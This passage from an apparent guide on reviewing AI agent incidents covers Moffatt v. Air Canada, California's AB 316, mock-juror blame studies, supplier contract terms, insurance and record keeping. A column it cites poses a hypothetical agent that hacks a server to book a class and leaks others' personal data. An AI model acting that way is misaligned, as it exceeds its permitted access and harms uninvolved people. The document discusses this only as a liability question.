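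Few readers would notice that "the threshold was set at 85" leaves out who set it. Looking for a human subject makes the omission clear. "Somebody set the threshold at 85" is uncomfortable to read in a report, but it is accurate, and it shows the company that it needs to start recording who makes these decisions. Reviewers shouldn't name an employee just because that person's login appears in the settings history.

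Making a person the subject of a sentence can mislead too. "The clerk approved the payment" may be true, but on its own it may also make her a moral crumple zone, blamed in place of the people who gave her 300 payments a day. For every sentence about the person nearest the error, reviewers should look for the earlier decision that put her in that position and report it in its own sentence, with its date. They should also show the draft to everyone it describes, by name or by role, and print any disagreement beside the finding.

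The same form works for repairs. "Lessons have been learned about screening" commits nobody to anything. "The head of compliance will test 200 altered names by 31 January and record the threshold she chooses, with her reasons" gives the next reviewers a person to ask and a date to check.

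## Answering customers, courts and regulators

A finding that names the policy manager and the process owner is useful inside the retailer, but a customer who is owed money has no reason to care which of them forgot to send a message. Customers, courts and regulators deal with the company as a whole, and they want to know whether it will honor what its software told customers and, if not, what it will pay.

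### The bereavement fare

The best-known case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), concerned a few hundred dollars. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision, the website's chatbot wrote that a customer who needed to travel immediately, or had already travelled, could claim a reduced bereavement fare by completing a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in that answer linked to a page that said the airline did not accept such requests after the trip.

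Moffatt paid C$794.98 to fly out and C$845.38 to fly back, and applied for the reduced fare on 17 November. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed to the link, and said the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. Air Canada still refused to pay, and Moffatt, who had no lawyer, claimed C$880.

The tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia, treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement carelessly, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this caused a loss. Air Canada owed the duty because it was selling a service to a consumer. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate.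 Moffatt's reliance was reasonable because a customer has no way of knowing that one part of a website is right and another wrong.

Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers wrote that this "in effect" made the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The separate-entity claim is therefore Rivers's description of the argument, but many later accounts attribute it to the airline, including the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), which repeats a press report. Air Canada's own argument was broader and stranger, since it would also mean that a company isn't liable for information from its call centre.

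Air Canada's more promising arguments failed for lack of evidence. It relied on its tariff, the airline's standard contract terms, but didn't file the relevant part. It gave no information about the nature of its chatbot, so Rivers had no evidence of testing or checking to weigh when he considered whether the airline had been careful. It denied Moffatt's figures without offering its own, although it was in the best position to know the bereavement fare. Rivers inferred that any evidence it held would not have helped its case. It also wanted credit for a C$200 coupon but could not show that Moffatt had accepted the coupon.

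Rivers calculated that the two flights should have cost C$979.48 and awarded C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees, a total of C$812.02. He seems to have added the two ticket prices incorrectly, using C$1,630.36 instead of C$1,640.36, so Moffatt probably received C$10 too little.

A post-incident review in February 2023 could have found most of the missing evidence, including the text the chatbot worked from and the number of other travellers who got the same answer. It might not have won the case, but it would have helped Air Canada decide whether a claim for a few hundred dollars was worth contesting.

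### How far the ruling reaches

No court has to follow *Moffatt*. The tribunal hears claims of up to C$5,000, and Rivers decided this one on written submissions alone, against an airline that had not submitted its contract. National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentation* says the rules on AI and corporate liability "probably won't be written in small claims court". The 2024 article *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot*, on Canadian technology lawyer Barry Sookman's website, calls the decision an incremental development, because earlier law had dealt with tools that people programmed in advance.

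PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) goes much further. It claims that *Moffatt* "established" companies' liability for what their AI systems say and that courts, regulators and insurers now agree, but it cites no other ruling. Later that year, in *AI chatbots and corporate liability*, Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha found no reported South African case about a chatbot, but they thought courts there might well reason as the tribunal did.

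Their prediction is sensible, because Rivers applied old rules that don't depend on AI. *AI Liability In Business Contracts* (2026), by the English law firm Barnes Law, lists the facts that would decide a similar dispute, including what the business told the customer, whether the customer reasonably relied on it, what loss followed, and what the business had promised.

Those facts can also favour the company. In May 2025 a court in Georgia dismissed the radio host Mark Walters's defamation claim against OpenAI. When a journalist asked ChatGPT about a real lawsuit, it made up an accusation that Walters had embezzled money. OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong, and the journalist soon realised the accusation was false. The comparison is loose, because Walters was not a customer and OpenAI was the supplier of the AI. But the case suggests that a clear warning can matter, especially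 when the reader has other reasons for doubt, and a grieving traveller asking an airline about its own fares has few such reasons.

Many disputes end without a ruling. *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* (Hughes, 2026) describes a BMW dealer in Toronto that withdrew its chatbot's offer to buy back a car, blaming an AI error, then honoured it after the broadcaster CBC asked about it. An outcome like this helps a customer who can get press attention, but it sets no precedent for later customers to cite.

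### California's ban on one defence

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed a plaintiff may no longer argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added this rule to the Civil Code as section 1714.46, effective 1 January 2026. *California Eliminates The "Autonomous AI" Defense*, a Baker Botts article on Mondaq, reads the three verbs as covering everyone from the company that trained the model to the business that uses the finished product.

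Under the section, a defendant may still raise other defences, including evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and the fault of other people or companies. Suppose a Californian shop's AI agent tells a customer that a bag is waterproof, and rain ruins the laptop inside it. The shop cannot argue that the agent made this up by itself, but it can argue that the customer left the bag open or that the manufacturer had supplied a false description. The customer must still prove her case, which will often mean showing that the shop was careless.

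The bill's sponsors, the Children's Advocacy Institute and the Organization for Social Media Safety, were mainly worried about harm to children and did not want to wait while companies tried out new theories in court. The institute pointed out that courts had taken 25 years to decide that Amazon's marketplace was subject to the same product liability law as a corner shop.

Opponents feared that the bill would shut out legitimate evidence. TechNet, a network of technology executives, told legislators that it would remove arguments about foreseeability, careful design and user error, and so risk making companies strictly liable. Chamber of Progress, another industry group, objected that California was restricting defences before anyone had settled when plaintiffs could sue. In *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that the bill did not change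 the basis for liability and removed only a theoretical defence that nobody appeared to have used in California and that would probably have failed.

The Senate later added the clause that protects the other defences, which addresses most of TechNet's complaint. The committee's reply also implies that the law changes little. If the defence would have failed anyway, banning it saves plaintiffs some time and argument but wins them few extra cases.

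The ban is hard to separate from one surviving defence, that the error was unforeseeable. The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), the analysis prepared for the final vote, expected defendants to argue that an AI had acted unforeseeably and described this as an argument the bill "seeks to foreclose". Yet the enacted text still allows evidence about foreseeability. A defendant who says that nobody could have predicted an answer comes close to saying that the AI produced it alone. Courts could separate the two by asking whether a careful company would have expected errors of that kind, even if it could not have predicted the particular one. This is only a suggestion, because no widely reported ruling has yet applied the section.

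### Where jurors put the AI's share

Jurors may blame the AI even if defendants aren't allowed to. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) recruited 199 Americans online to act as mock jurors. Each judged two of four invented cases, which involved a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business files. In the first round, participants divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that offered the AI system, the person who used it and the system itself.

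Of the 190 participants who passed the comprehension checks in both of their cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault at least once. Participants blamed the AI in a quarter of all judgments. They did so more often in the manuscript and deleted-files cases, where the researchers had written the company a part in causing the harm (37% to 40% of judgments), than in the other two cases (10% to 16%).

The researchers then told participants that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. Three participants who had given identical answers about the manuscript each divided it differently.

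| | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, first round | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Juror A, second round | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Juror B, second round | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Juror C, second round | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Juror A moved the AI's whole share to the company. Juror B removed the AI and enlarged the other shares in proportion, so the victim's 10 out of the remaining 85 became 12%. Juror C cut the company's share and more than doubled the victim's.

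Nguyen and colleagues define blame leakage as the AI's share of the blame moving to the victim or the user, and they measure it against two standards. If the company should take the AI's whole share, as an employer does for an employee, blame leaked in 71 of 97 judgments (73%). If everyone should take a proportional part of it, blame leaked in 26 of 95 (27%). The proportional standard has some support in American law, since courts and legislatures that reallocate the share of a party who cannot pay usually divide it proportionally. The employee standard seems fairer to a customer, because the company chose to use the software and she did not, but American courts have not settled whether it applies to AI.

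The experiment had no group that answered twice without hearing about the AI's legal status, so some of the shift in blame may have come from people simply reconsidering their answers. The 97 judgments came from only 74 people, who read a paragraph about each case and did not discuss it with other jurors or hear from lawyers. The result shows that blame can shift in this way, but it is much weaker evidence of how often that would happen in a real trial.

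A small increase in a victim's share of the fault can cost her a lot. If the loss in the manuscript case were $100,000 and the victim's compensation fell in proportion to her fault, Juror C's change of mind would reduce that compensation from $90,000 to $75,000. Under contributory negligence, an older rule that a few states keep, a victim with any fault recovers nothing, so a juror who moved one point of fault to a blameless victim would cost her all her compensation.

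A Californian jury under AB 316 would be in roughly the same position as the participants in the second round. The law stops a company from blaming the AI, but it doesn't assign the AI's share of the blame to the company, and it lets the company present evidence that others were at fault. The company could still argue, as Air Canada did, that the customer should have followed the link. Rivers rejected that argument, but a jury might assign the customer a tenth of the blame.

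However, a business that deploys AI might not gain from the leak, because the "deployer" in the experiment is the company that offers an AI system for others to use. A jury may see a business that buys such a system and gives it work as more like the user, so blame could move towards the business as well as away from it. Within the business, blame could fall on the employee who typed the instruction.

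Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and users who deploy or use generative AI carelessly, which would let the victim collect the whole award from any one of them. This would help when blame shifts to a user with no money, but not in the 23 judgments (24% of those that had blamed the AI) where blame shifted only to the victim.

Jurors who understood such a rule might invent some fault for a rich company. In a third round, the researchers explained a rule of this kind to some participants and gave them a calculator that showed the resulting payments. Only 10 of 258 judgments crossed a threshold that changed who paid, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who had learned rules without thresholds. One participant reduced the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough for the victim to receive compensation, and called it a "small adjustment". Most of those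 who gave a reason cited the facts of the case and did not mention the money.

### Why an unread renewal still binds the company

A company may also be bound by a contract that its software handled and nobody read. In the hypothetical renewal case, the signature on the original contract already covered renewals, so the vendor needed no further consent for another year at $256,800, even if the company argues that no person agreed to it.

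The vendor's reminder still counts as received if only the AI agent read it. Every US state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999. Under section 15, a company has received an electronic message once it reaches the system the company uses for such messages, in a form that system can process, "even if no individual is aware of its receipt".

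Section 14 of UETA covers software that accepts an offer itself. Under the act, a program is an "electronic agent" if somebody uses it to start an action or respond to a message without a person's review. Two such programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. If the vendor in the constructed case had sent a new order form and the company's AI agent had accepted it, the company would probably have a contract.

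UETA applies only if both sides have agreed to deal electronically, though a court can infer this from their conduct. Ordinary contract law still decides what the terms are, and the program's act must be attributable to the company. The drafters foresaw that programs might one day learn and write their own instructions, and said in their official comment that courts could interpret the definition of "electronic agent" accordingly.

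An electronic agent is not an agent in the legal sense, as an employee or a broker can be. The American Law Institute's restatement of agency law describes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. A company therefore can't escape a purchase by its software simply by saying that the software exceeded its authority. The company had given the software access to the purchasing mailbox, and the vendor could not see the company's internal spending limits.

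American courts reached a similar result long before UETA. In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), a driver had an accident after his insurance policy had lapsed. He then paid the premium, and the insurer's computer reinstated the policy from a date before the accident. State Farm argued that holding it to the reinstated policy would show a distaste for modern business practices. The federal appeals court wrote that "if the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault," and held State Farm to the policy.

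The judges reasoned that a computer does only what its programmers tell it, which describes a large language model poorly. The Singapore Court of Appeal relied on a similar premise in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Two programs had traded cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate, and the company running the exchange reversed the trades. The court held that the company had no right to reverse them. To decide whether one side had exploited the other's mistake, the majority looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the program, since the program could only follow his instructions. The programmer's knowledge would matter less with an AI agent, and a court might have to look at what the company knew when it set the agent to work. A seller still takes a risk under ordinary rules about mistake if it knows a buyer's agent has misread a price and hurries to accept the order.

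Before writing off the $115,560 spent on unused seats, the reviewers should check whether a local law protects the company. Some states require sellers to remind even business customers about automatic renewals. In New York, a clause that automatically renews a contract for "service, maintenance or repair" of property is unenforceable unless the seller gives the customer written notice of it, delivered in person or by certified mail, 15 to 30 days before the customer's deadline for declining renewal. For a deadline of 2 November, the notice would be due between 3 and 18 October, and an email to the agent's mailbox would not be enough. Whether a software subscription counts as such a service is open to argument, but the sum is large enough to justify paying for a lawyer's opinion.

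### What financial regulators expect

Financial firms answer to regulators even when no customer has complained. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, discussed AI agents in its annual oversight report for 2026. According to PYMNTS, FINRA warned firms to develop procedures for agents that may act beyond what their users intended. It also mentioned agents that act without human approval, and agents that take many steps, which makes their results hard to trace. It suggested that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems and data, where a person should step in, how to track what the agent does, and how to restrict it.

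These suggestions created no new duties. But FINRA's existing rules, including the duty to supervise the business, apply whatever technology a firm uses. Ignoring the advice about tracking would not in itself breach a rule, but a broker could breach one if its agent made improper trades for months and nobody was in a position to notice.

Existing rules also set deadlines that a firm can miss if its review is slow. FINRA's Rule 4530 requires a firm to report certain serious violations of its own within 30 days of when it concluded, or reasonably should have concluded, that they happened, so leaving a review unfinished does not extend the deadline.

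Consumer banking has some of the strictest deadlines. Under the US rule known as Regulation E, when a customer reports an error in an electronic payment, even by phone, the bank normally has 10 business days to investigate, or up to 45 days if it credits the disputed money to the account in the meantime. If a customer types "I never made this payment" to a chatbot, and the chatbot replies with advice on choosing a stronger password, the bank may have received a notice that none of its staff know about. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned in 2023 that chatbots could fail to recognise when customers were invoking their legal rights.

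Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* extends the point to other businesses. Even if a chatbot had no power to waive a fee or change a contract, the company may have misled a customer who reasonably relied on the answer, missed a deadline that the customer's message started, or taken on a duty to investigate and look for other people who received the same answer. Similar problems can arise inside a company, for instance when a chatbot tells an employee that a contract needs no legal review.

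### Telling the people affected

The reviewers should first tell the affected people who can still avoid a loss. In the constructed refund case, these are the customers who have the agent's 60-day promise but have not yet used it. The retailer can write to them before it finds out why the agent had the old policy. It knew enough to do so on Monday morning, when it changed the agent's permissions.

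Two of these customers can have different legal claims. Damages for misrepresentation put a customer where she would have been if the company had not made the false statement, which can differ from where she would be if the statement were true. A customer who asked 20 days after her purchase could still have returned the goods under the new 30-day limit, so if she waited because of the agent's answer, she lost a refund. A customer who asked on day 45 had already missed that limit, so he may have lost nothing by relying on the answer. He might still argue that the agent made him a binding offer, or that the retailer could not shorten the period for goods he had already bought.

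The retailer could sort its customers into these groups, but the late refunds averaged $84, so sorting would be a poor use of time. It would do better to honour the 60 days for everyone who received the promise. It should also let the 137 late refunds stand, because those customers returned their goods on terms its own agent had confirmed, and if it took the money back, it would have to return the goods too.

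The message should go to each customer individually, give the dates and the remedy, and name a person who can reply. In the constructed case it might read:

*On Friday we shortened our return period from 60 days to 30. Until Monday morning, our automated assistant was still telling customers that they had 60 days, and it told you this on Saturday. We will keep to that. You can return your order for a full refund until 60 days after you bought it. If you have already had a return refused, reply to this message and Dana Weiss in customer service will correct it.*

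The message mentions the automated assistant so that the customer can recognise the conversation, not as an excuse. "Our AI made an error" would leave the customer wondering whether the promise still stands.

Under Financial Conduct Authority guidance, a British financial firm that discovers a recurring or systemic problem should consider customers who may have lost out but have not complained. Where appropriate, it should offer them redress or a proper chance to claim it. Retailers and airlines could do the same. In February 2023, Air Canada knew that its chatbot had misled one traveller, but the ruling does not record whether the airline looked for others.

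Some incidents must be reported by a fixed deadline. If an agent sends one customer's name and address to another along with a refund, the company may have a personal data breach. Under EU and UK data protection law, it then has 72 hours from becoming aware of the breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put the people affected at risk. If the risk to them is high, it must also tell them without undue delay. In other cases, a company can be required to stay silent or have reason to wait. An American bank that files a report of suspicious activity must not tell the customer, and a company that has paid a restricted vendor should take legal advice on reporting to the sanctions authority before it writes to the vendor.

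Companies sometimes keep quiet because they fear that an apology will count against them. In British Columbia, where Moffatt brought the claim, a law in force since 2006 says that an apology is not an admission of fault and cannot be used to prove liability. Other places give less protection. Many liability policies also forbid the insured company to admit liability without the insurer's consent. An insured company should call its insurer on the first day and ask only for permission to state the facts and put things right.

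Customers also need a way to reach a person, because the AI that gave the wrong answer may give it again. From 1 January 2027, a business in California whose customer is stuck with a chatbot will have to try to connect the customer with a person within 15 minutes or call back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). The person who takes the call needs the text of the conversation and the authority to correct the mistake. Air Canada's representative saw Moffatt's screenshot and agreed that the chatbot's answer was misleading, but the refund still took another year and a tribunal ruling.

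## Claiming against the software supplier

The tribunal never learned whether Air Canada had bought its chatbot from another company, and the answer would not have affected the claim, because Moffatt dealt only with the airline. A deployer that has paid a customer can still try to recover the money from its software supplier. That claim depends on the deployer's contract with the supplier, and it can fail even if the deployer clearly owed the customer the money.

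An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses from certain claims. According to an opinion article in Observer, a supplier's indemnity may reimburse the deployer but doesn't prevent the customer from suing, and neither the customer nor a regulator has agreed to it. Some of the customer's rights also survive any disclaimer. Under UETA, a person who makes a mistake while dealing with an automated system can often undo the transaction if the system gave no chance to correct it. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) notes that no contract can vary this rule.

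Reviewers should therefore write two documents. The first should set out what the company owes the people affected, and the company should act on it at once. The second should set out what the supplier promised, whether it broke that promise and which evidence might disappear. If a single document covers both, the people affected have to wait while the two companies argue. The staff who write it also have a reason to play down their own part in the error, since anything they admit will help the supplier.

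The company should also record why it paid each customer. If the retailer in the constructed refund case honours the 60-day promise for everyone, a supplier could fairly refuse to cover refunds to customers who lost nothing by relying on it.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

In the May 2025 version of its agreement with business customers, OpenAI makes the customer "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs" and for judging whether they are accurate. OpenAI promises that its services will match their documentation in all material respects, and otherwise supplies them "as is". Neither side can recover lost profits from the other, and neither is liable for more than the customer paid in the 12 months before the event that led to the claim. The main exceptions to these limits are gross negligence, wilful misconduct and the indemnities.

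Loyal Agents, a project that studies AI agents' terms, lists a newer version of the agreement, dated 1 January 2026. An automated summary by ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, still describes the 12-month cap and the exclusion of lost profits.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, cover Dots, the company's personal agents, and related features. The customer is "responsible for actions they take and content they share on your behalf". The customer must also set appropriate limits, review what the agents do and promptly report payment errors to the bank or payment provider. A business whose agent pays the wrong person therefore has to contact its bank first and has little prospect of recovering the money from OpenAI.

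OpenAI indemnifies business customers against claims that an output infringes someone's intellectual property, unless they ignored its safety features or should have known about the infringement. Mondaq's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* describes a similar promise from Anthropic that took effect in January 2024, and a ConductAtlas summary from October 2026 still lists intellectual property indemnities in Anthropic's terms. These indemnities might cover a shop whose agent copies a photographer's picture into an advertisement, but they would not cover one whose agent refunds the wrong customer.

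OpenAI's agreement also requires customers to indemnify it. If a shopper sues OpenAI over a chatbot that a shop built with its models, the shop may have to pay OpenAI's legal costs and any damages. A customer that wants OpenAI to cover a copyright claim must notify it promptly and let it control the defence, so a company that settles the claim first may lose the indemnity.

Customers have even less protection for features that the supplier labels as a preview or beta. OpenAI accepts no liability for them. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit recovery to $1,000 or the customer's fees for the previous 12 months, whichever is less, so a customer that pays $400,000 a year could recover at most $1,000. Reviewers should therefore check which label the feature carried on the day of the error.

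These terms are typical. Barry reports in *AI Terms of Service Hope You Don't Read the Fine Print* that every major supplier of AI to businesses disclaims accuracy and excludes liability for consequential losses, and that most cap damages at a year's fees.

### Meta's "solely responsible" clause

In November 2026 the law firm Dickinson Wright wrote in *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* that one of the biggest AI builders was making business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. The firm did not name the company, but its description matches Meta's updated Commercial Terms, which were due to take effect on 30 October. According to *Meta's New Commercial Terms* in the National Law Review, Meta wrote that its AI features may make mistakes and that customers "are solely responsible for and assume any and all risks" associated with them.

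That clause does not appear to be in force. The Legal 500's *I Almost Told The Reporter There Was Nothing Here* (2026) reports that Meta paused the new terms indefinitely, after objections to a different provision that would have let it collect data from businesses' websites.

Business customers still carry most of the risk under Meta's other terms. The Commercial Terms of March 2024, as quoted by ConductAtlas, require businesses to indemnify Meta against claims related to their services and content. Another ConductAtlas record quotes a cap on Meta's liability of $100 or the past year's payments, whichever is greater. Meta's separate Business AI Terms cover agents that answer customers on services such as WhatsApp. National Law Review gives the example of an agent that misstates a refund policy. The business could face the customer's claim and also have to pay for Meta's defence, although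 a court might not always enforce the indemnity.

Meta's wording was less unusual than the coverage suggested, since OpenAI was already using the words "solely responsible" in 2025. Meta's update stood out because any business that kept using its products would have accepted the terms without a chance to negotiate. Nguyen and colleagues reason that developers and deployers are usually corporations, which can bargain over how to share the risk. That applies to large companies such as banks, but not to small businesses such as a florist using WhatsApp.

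### What the deployer has to show

A wrong answer from the agent does not by itself show that the supplier broke its contract. Mondaq's *Spotlight On Agentic AI* says that UK law requires suppliers of services to use reasonable care and skill, and that many contracts replace this duty with "good industry practice". Both standards concern how the supplier built and ran the agent, so neither guarantees accurate results. Evidence that the supplier skipped its tests or concealed a known weakness would help a claim more than evidence that the agent issued one incorrect refund.

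The deployer also has to show that its own settings, instructions or permissions did not cause the loss. That requirement defeats most of the claims that the three constructed cases might suggest. The retailer's outdated policy text caused all but six of the late refunds, and those six come to about $500, too little to justify a dispute. In the renewal case, the agent filed the notice as instructed.

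The claim against the software supplier is less clear-cut. If the threshold of 85 was the supplier's default, and its manual recommended that number for restricted-party screening, the company has an argument against the supplier. That argument fails if the company's own administrator entered the number. Nobody recorded which happened.

Mayer Brown's *The Risks And Disputes That May Arise In Agentic AI* (2026) has a better example for a claimant. A company tells an agent to buy ten chairs at $100 each, and the agent instead buys one chair 1,000 times, spending $100,000 instead of $1,000. If the company paid the software supplier $12,000 in the past year, a cap equal to 12 months' fees would leave at least $87,000 of the $99,000 loss uncovered, so the company would try to prove gross negligence to get past the cap. The supplier would ask why anyone had let the agent place 1,000 orders without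 a limit.

A deployer that has broken the supplier's rules is in a weaker position to claim. Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic's usage policy, in force since 12 November, requires human oversight of high-impact decisions about people. A lender that let an agent reject applicants unsupervised would have to explain the lack of oversight before claiming for the agent's mistakes.

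Ending the contract may be worth more than damages. Mayer Brown expects customers to argue that they can leave a multi-year contract early if an agent regularly fails at its job. It also expects claims over updates that make an agent worse. Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, a customer may leave if an update materially reduces what the service can do, but must act within five business days of OpenAI's email. The company in the constructed renewal case would probably have missed that deadline too, because nobody answered its purchasing mailbox.

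### Evidence in the supplier's hands

The deployer can usually prove what it told the agent. Proving what changed inside the supplier's product is harder.

| What the deployer has to show | Useful record | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| What the supplier promised | The contract and documentation as they read that day | Both, if the deployer saved a copy |
| The agent had the right text, settings and limits | Prompts, documents and permissions | Deployer |
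| The supplier's product changed or failed | Model version, update history, internal filters and errors | Supplier |
| The supplier knew about the weakness | Test results and other customers' reports | Supplier |

Running the case through both the old model and its replacement can show that the update probably caused the error, but not that the supplier was careless.

The supplier may hold a copy of the conversation even if the deployer had asked it to store nothing. Anthropic, for example, may keep inputs and outputs for certain models it designates, despite an earlier promise of zero retention. Anthropic's right to keep these records does not mean the customer has a right to receive them. If the deployer uses the model through Amazon's or Google's cloud, it may also need to ask the cloud company for the records.

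A company that cancels its contract can lose evidence for its claim, so it should obtain its records first. Under the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI deletes the customer's content within 30 days after the contract ends, with some exceptions.

When several companies' systems work together, each company may have a complete log of what its own system did, but no record of what passed between the systems. The Observer article gives the hypothetical example of one agent diagnosing a patient, another writing the prescription and a third at the pharmacy dispensing the wrong drug. The article predicts that large buyers will demand such records in their contracts before lawmakers require them. Customers do better to ask before signing, because a supplier has little reason to offer the records once a customer has threatened to sue.

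### How lawmakers divide the fault

According to Nguyen and colleagues, the 2026 law that replaced Colorado's AI Act covers discrimination claims over consequential decisions that automated technology materially influenced. It divides liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. If a rejected job applicant won $100,000, and the court found the developer 30% at fault for training its tool on biased records and the employer 70% at fault for ignoring warnings, the developer's share would be $30,000 and the employer's $70,000.

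A court dividing damages needs such percentages, but reviewers looking for what to repair do not. The Colorado rule would not help with a wrong refund or a missed renewal, since neither involves discrimination. California's AB 316 bars developers and deployers from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but it leaves the division of liability between them to existing law.

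In May 2026 a working group of lawyers and technologists convened by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a discussion paper on liability for AI agents. *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*, a Business Times column by an executive at Singapore's government technology agency, illustrates the problem with an example. A woman tells an AI agent to book a class at midnight. The server holding her data is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks it and leaks other people's personal information.

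Ordinary negligence law fits such a case badly. The company that built the model has never heard of the server's owner, and a cyberattack bears little relation to the task of booking a class. The cause might be the woman's instruction, a gap in the deployer's safety rules or something in the model's training. Finding out which could require system logs, training data and proprietary code that an ordinary consumer will never see.

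Making certain companies pay regardless of fault would avoid most of these difficulties. The column is only partly right to object that a careful company would then face the same exposure as a careless one and lose its incentive to test. If testing cuts a company's incidents from ten a year to two, and each costs $50,000, the company saves $400,000 a year without anyone having to judge whether it was careful. The objection is stronger for deployers, which might set looser limits on their agents if the supplier always paid.

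Dickinson Wright reports that two US senators, Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, announced an AI Agent Accountability Act in October 2026. The proposal could make both the builders of AI agents and the businesses that run them liable, under civil and criminal law, when agents hack into other people's systems.

Customers may also sue the supplier directly. In November 2026 a New York state enforcement attorney warned that terms of service might not fully protect the makers of agents that mishandle users' money (Hill, 2026, *NY Enforcer Flags Product Liability Risk For AI Agent Makers*). The deployer's cap would not limit a successful customer's claim, but the supplier might then demand repayment from the deployer under an indemnity.

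### Why the EU's product rules leave out lost money

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. A deployer without the supplier's logs would benefit from similar help in its own claim.

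The directive does not help the deployer, because it compensates only people, and only for death, injury, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and loss of data that they do not use professionally. A company whose AI agent pays $64,000 to the wrong vendor cannot claim under the directive, because the company is not a person and has lost only money.

If suppliers had to cover purely financial losses even when they were not at fault, a single error, such as a wrong price copied by thousands of traders, could lead to enormous claims. Lawmakers generally leave such losses to contracts and negligence law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault in AI cases easier to prove, but abandoned it in 2025.

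### Insurance

Insurance can cover what a contract with the supplier does not, but in 2026 a deployer cannot assume that its existing policies do. Many older policies do not mention AI, so the insurer and the customer are left to argue about what the general wording covers. Since January 2026, Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, has offered optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for policies that cover professional errors and claims against directors. According to the Financial Times, AIG and Great American also sought regulators' permission to exclude AI risks, although AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions at the time.

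The Berkley exclusion matters more for the errors in the constructed cases. General liability insurance mainly covers injuries, damaged property and harm from advertising, so it would rarely pay for a wrong refund even without an exclusion. Professional liability insurance might pay if the error cost a client money.

Specialist insurers sell cover for the gap. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup, tests agents against its own standard before insuring them. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy through insurers at Lloyd's of London that pays when an AI system performs worse than it did when the insurer assessed it. Armilla told the Financial Times that it would have covered Air Canada's loss only if the chatbot had performed worse than expected.

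On that test, the hypothetical retailer would probably recover nothing, because its agent kept applying the text it had and did not get worse over the weekend. A company that wants cover for such errors should ask the insurer, before buying, whether the policy pays when the agent works properly but an employee has given it the wrong document.

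## Keeping records that can answer the question

An insurer, a court or a reviewer can use only the evidence that somebody kept. Companies often save whatever their software produces, then discover after an incident that they have every message the agent sent but nothing to show who let it pay refunds. It is better to list the questions reviewers will ask and make sure there is a record to answer each one, with someone responsible for keeping it and a date for deleting it.

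### Seven questions

| Question | Record that answers it | Who keeps it | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the software do? | The agent's activity log, and the payment processor's own list of payments | IT (log), finance (list) | Log 12 months, list six years |
| What information did it have? | The customer's messages, and the data and documents the agent received | IT | 12 months |
| Which version of the rules did it apply? | Every version of the policy, instructions, model and settings, with dates of use | Process owner, with a copy in IT | Six years after the last decision made under it |
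| Who gave it the authority? | The permission, its limits, who granted it and when it ended | Finance | Six years after it ended |
| Which checks did the decision pass? | The result of each check, with the settings and lists it used | The team that runs the check | Six years, or ten for US sanctions |
| Who approved it? | The approver's name, the time and what the screen showed | Administrator of the approval system | Six years |
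| Who heard about it? | A copy of each message, with the recipient and date | Customer service or purchasing | Six years |

These periods are starting points. Six years is the time limit for most contract claims in England and New York, and companies elsewhere should look up their own limit. Since March 2025, companies have had to keep records of transactions covered by US sanctions rules for ten years instead of five. Full conversations contain more personal information than the other records, so they should be kept for less time. Twelve months is enough for most of them, as long as somebody can suspend deletion when a dispute begins.

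No one should have the only copy of a record that might show their own mistake, so the table gives IT a copy of the process owner's rules. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping activity logs, system documentation and tool information, which would be enough to answer the first three questions and part of the fifth. The deployer has to create the other records itself.

### A decision record for one refund

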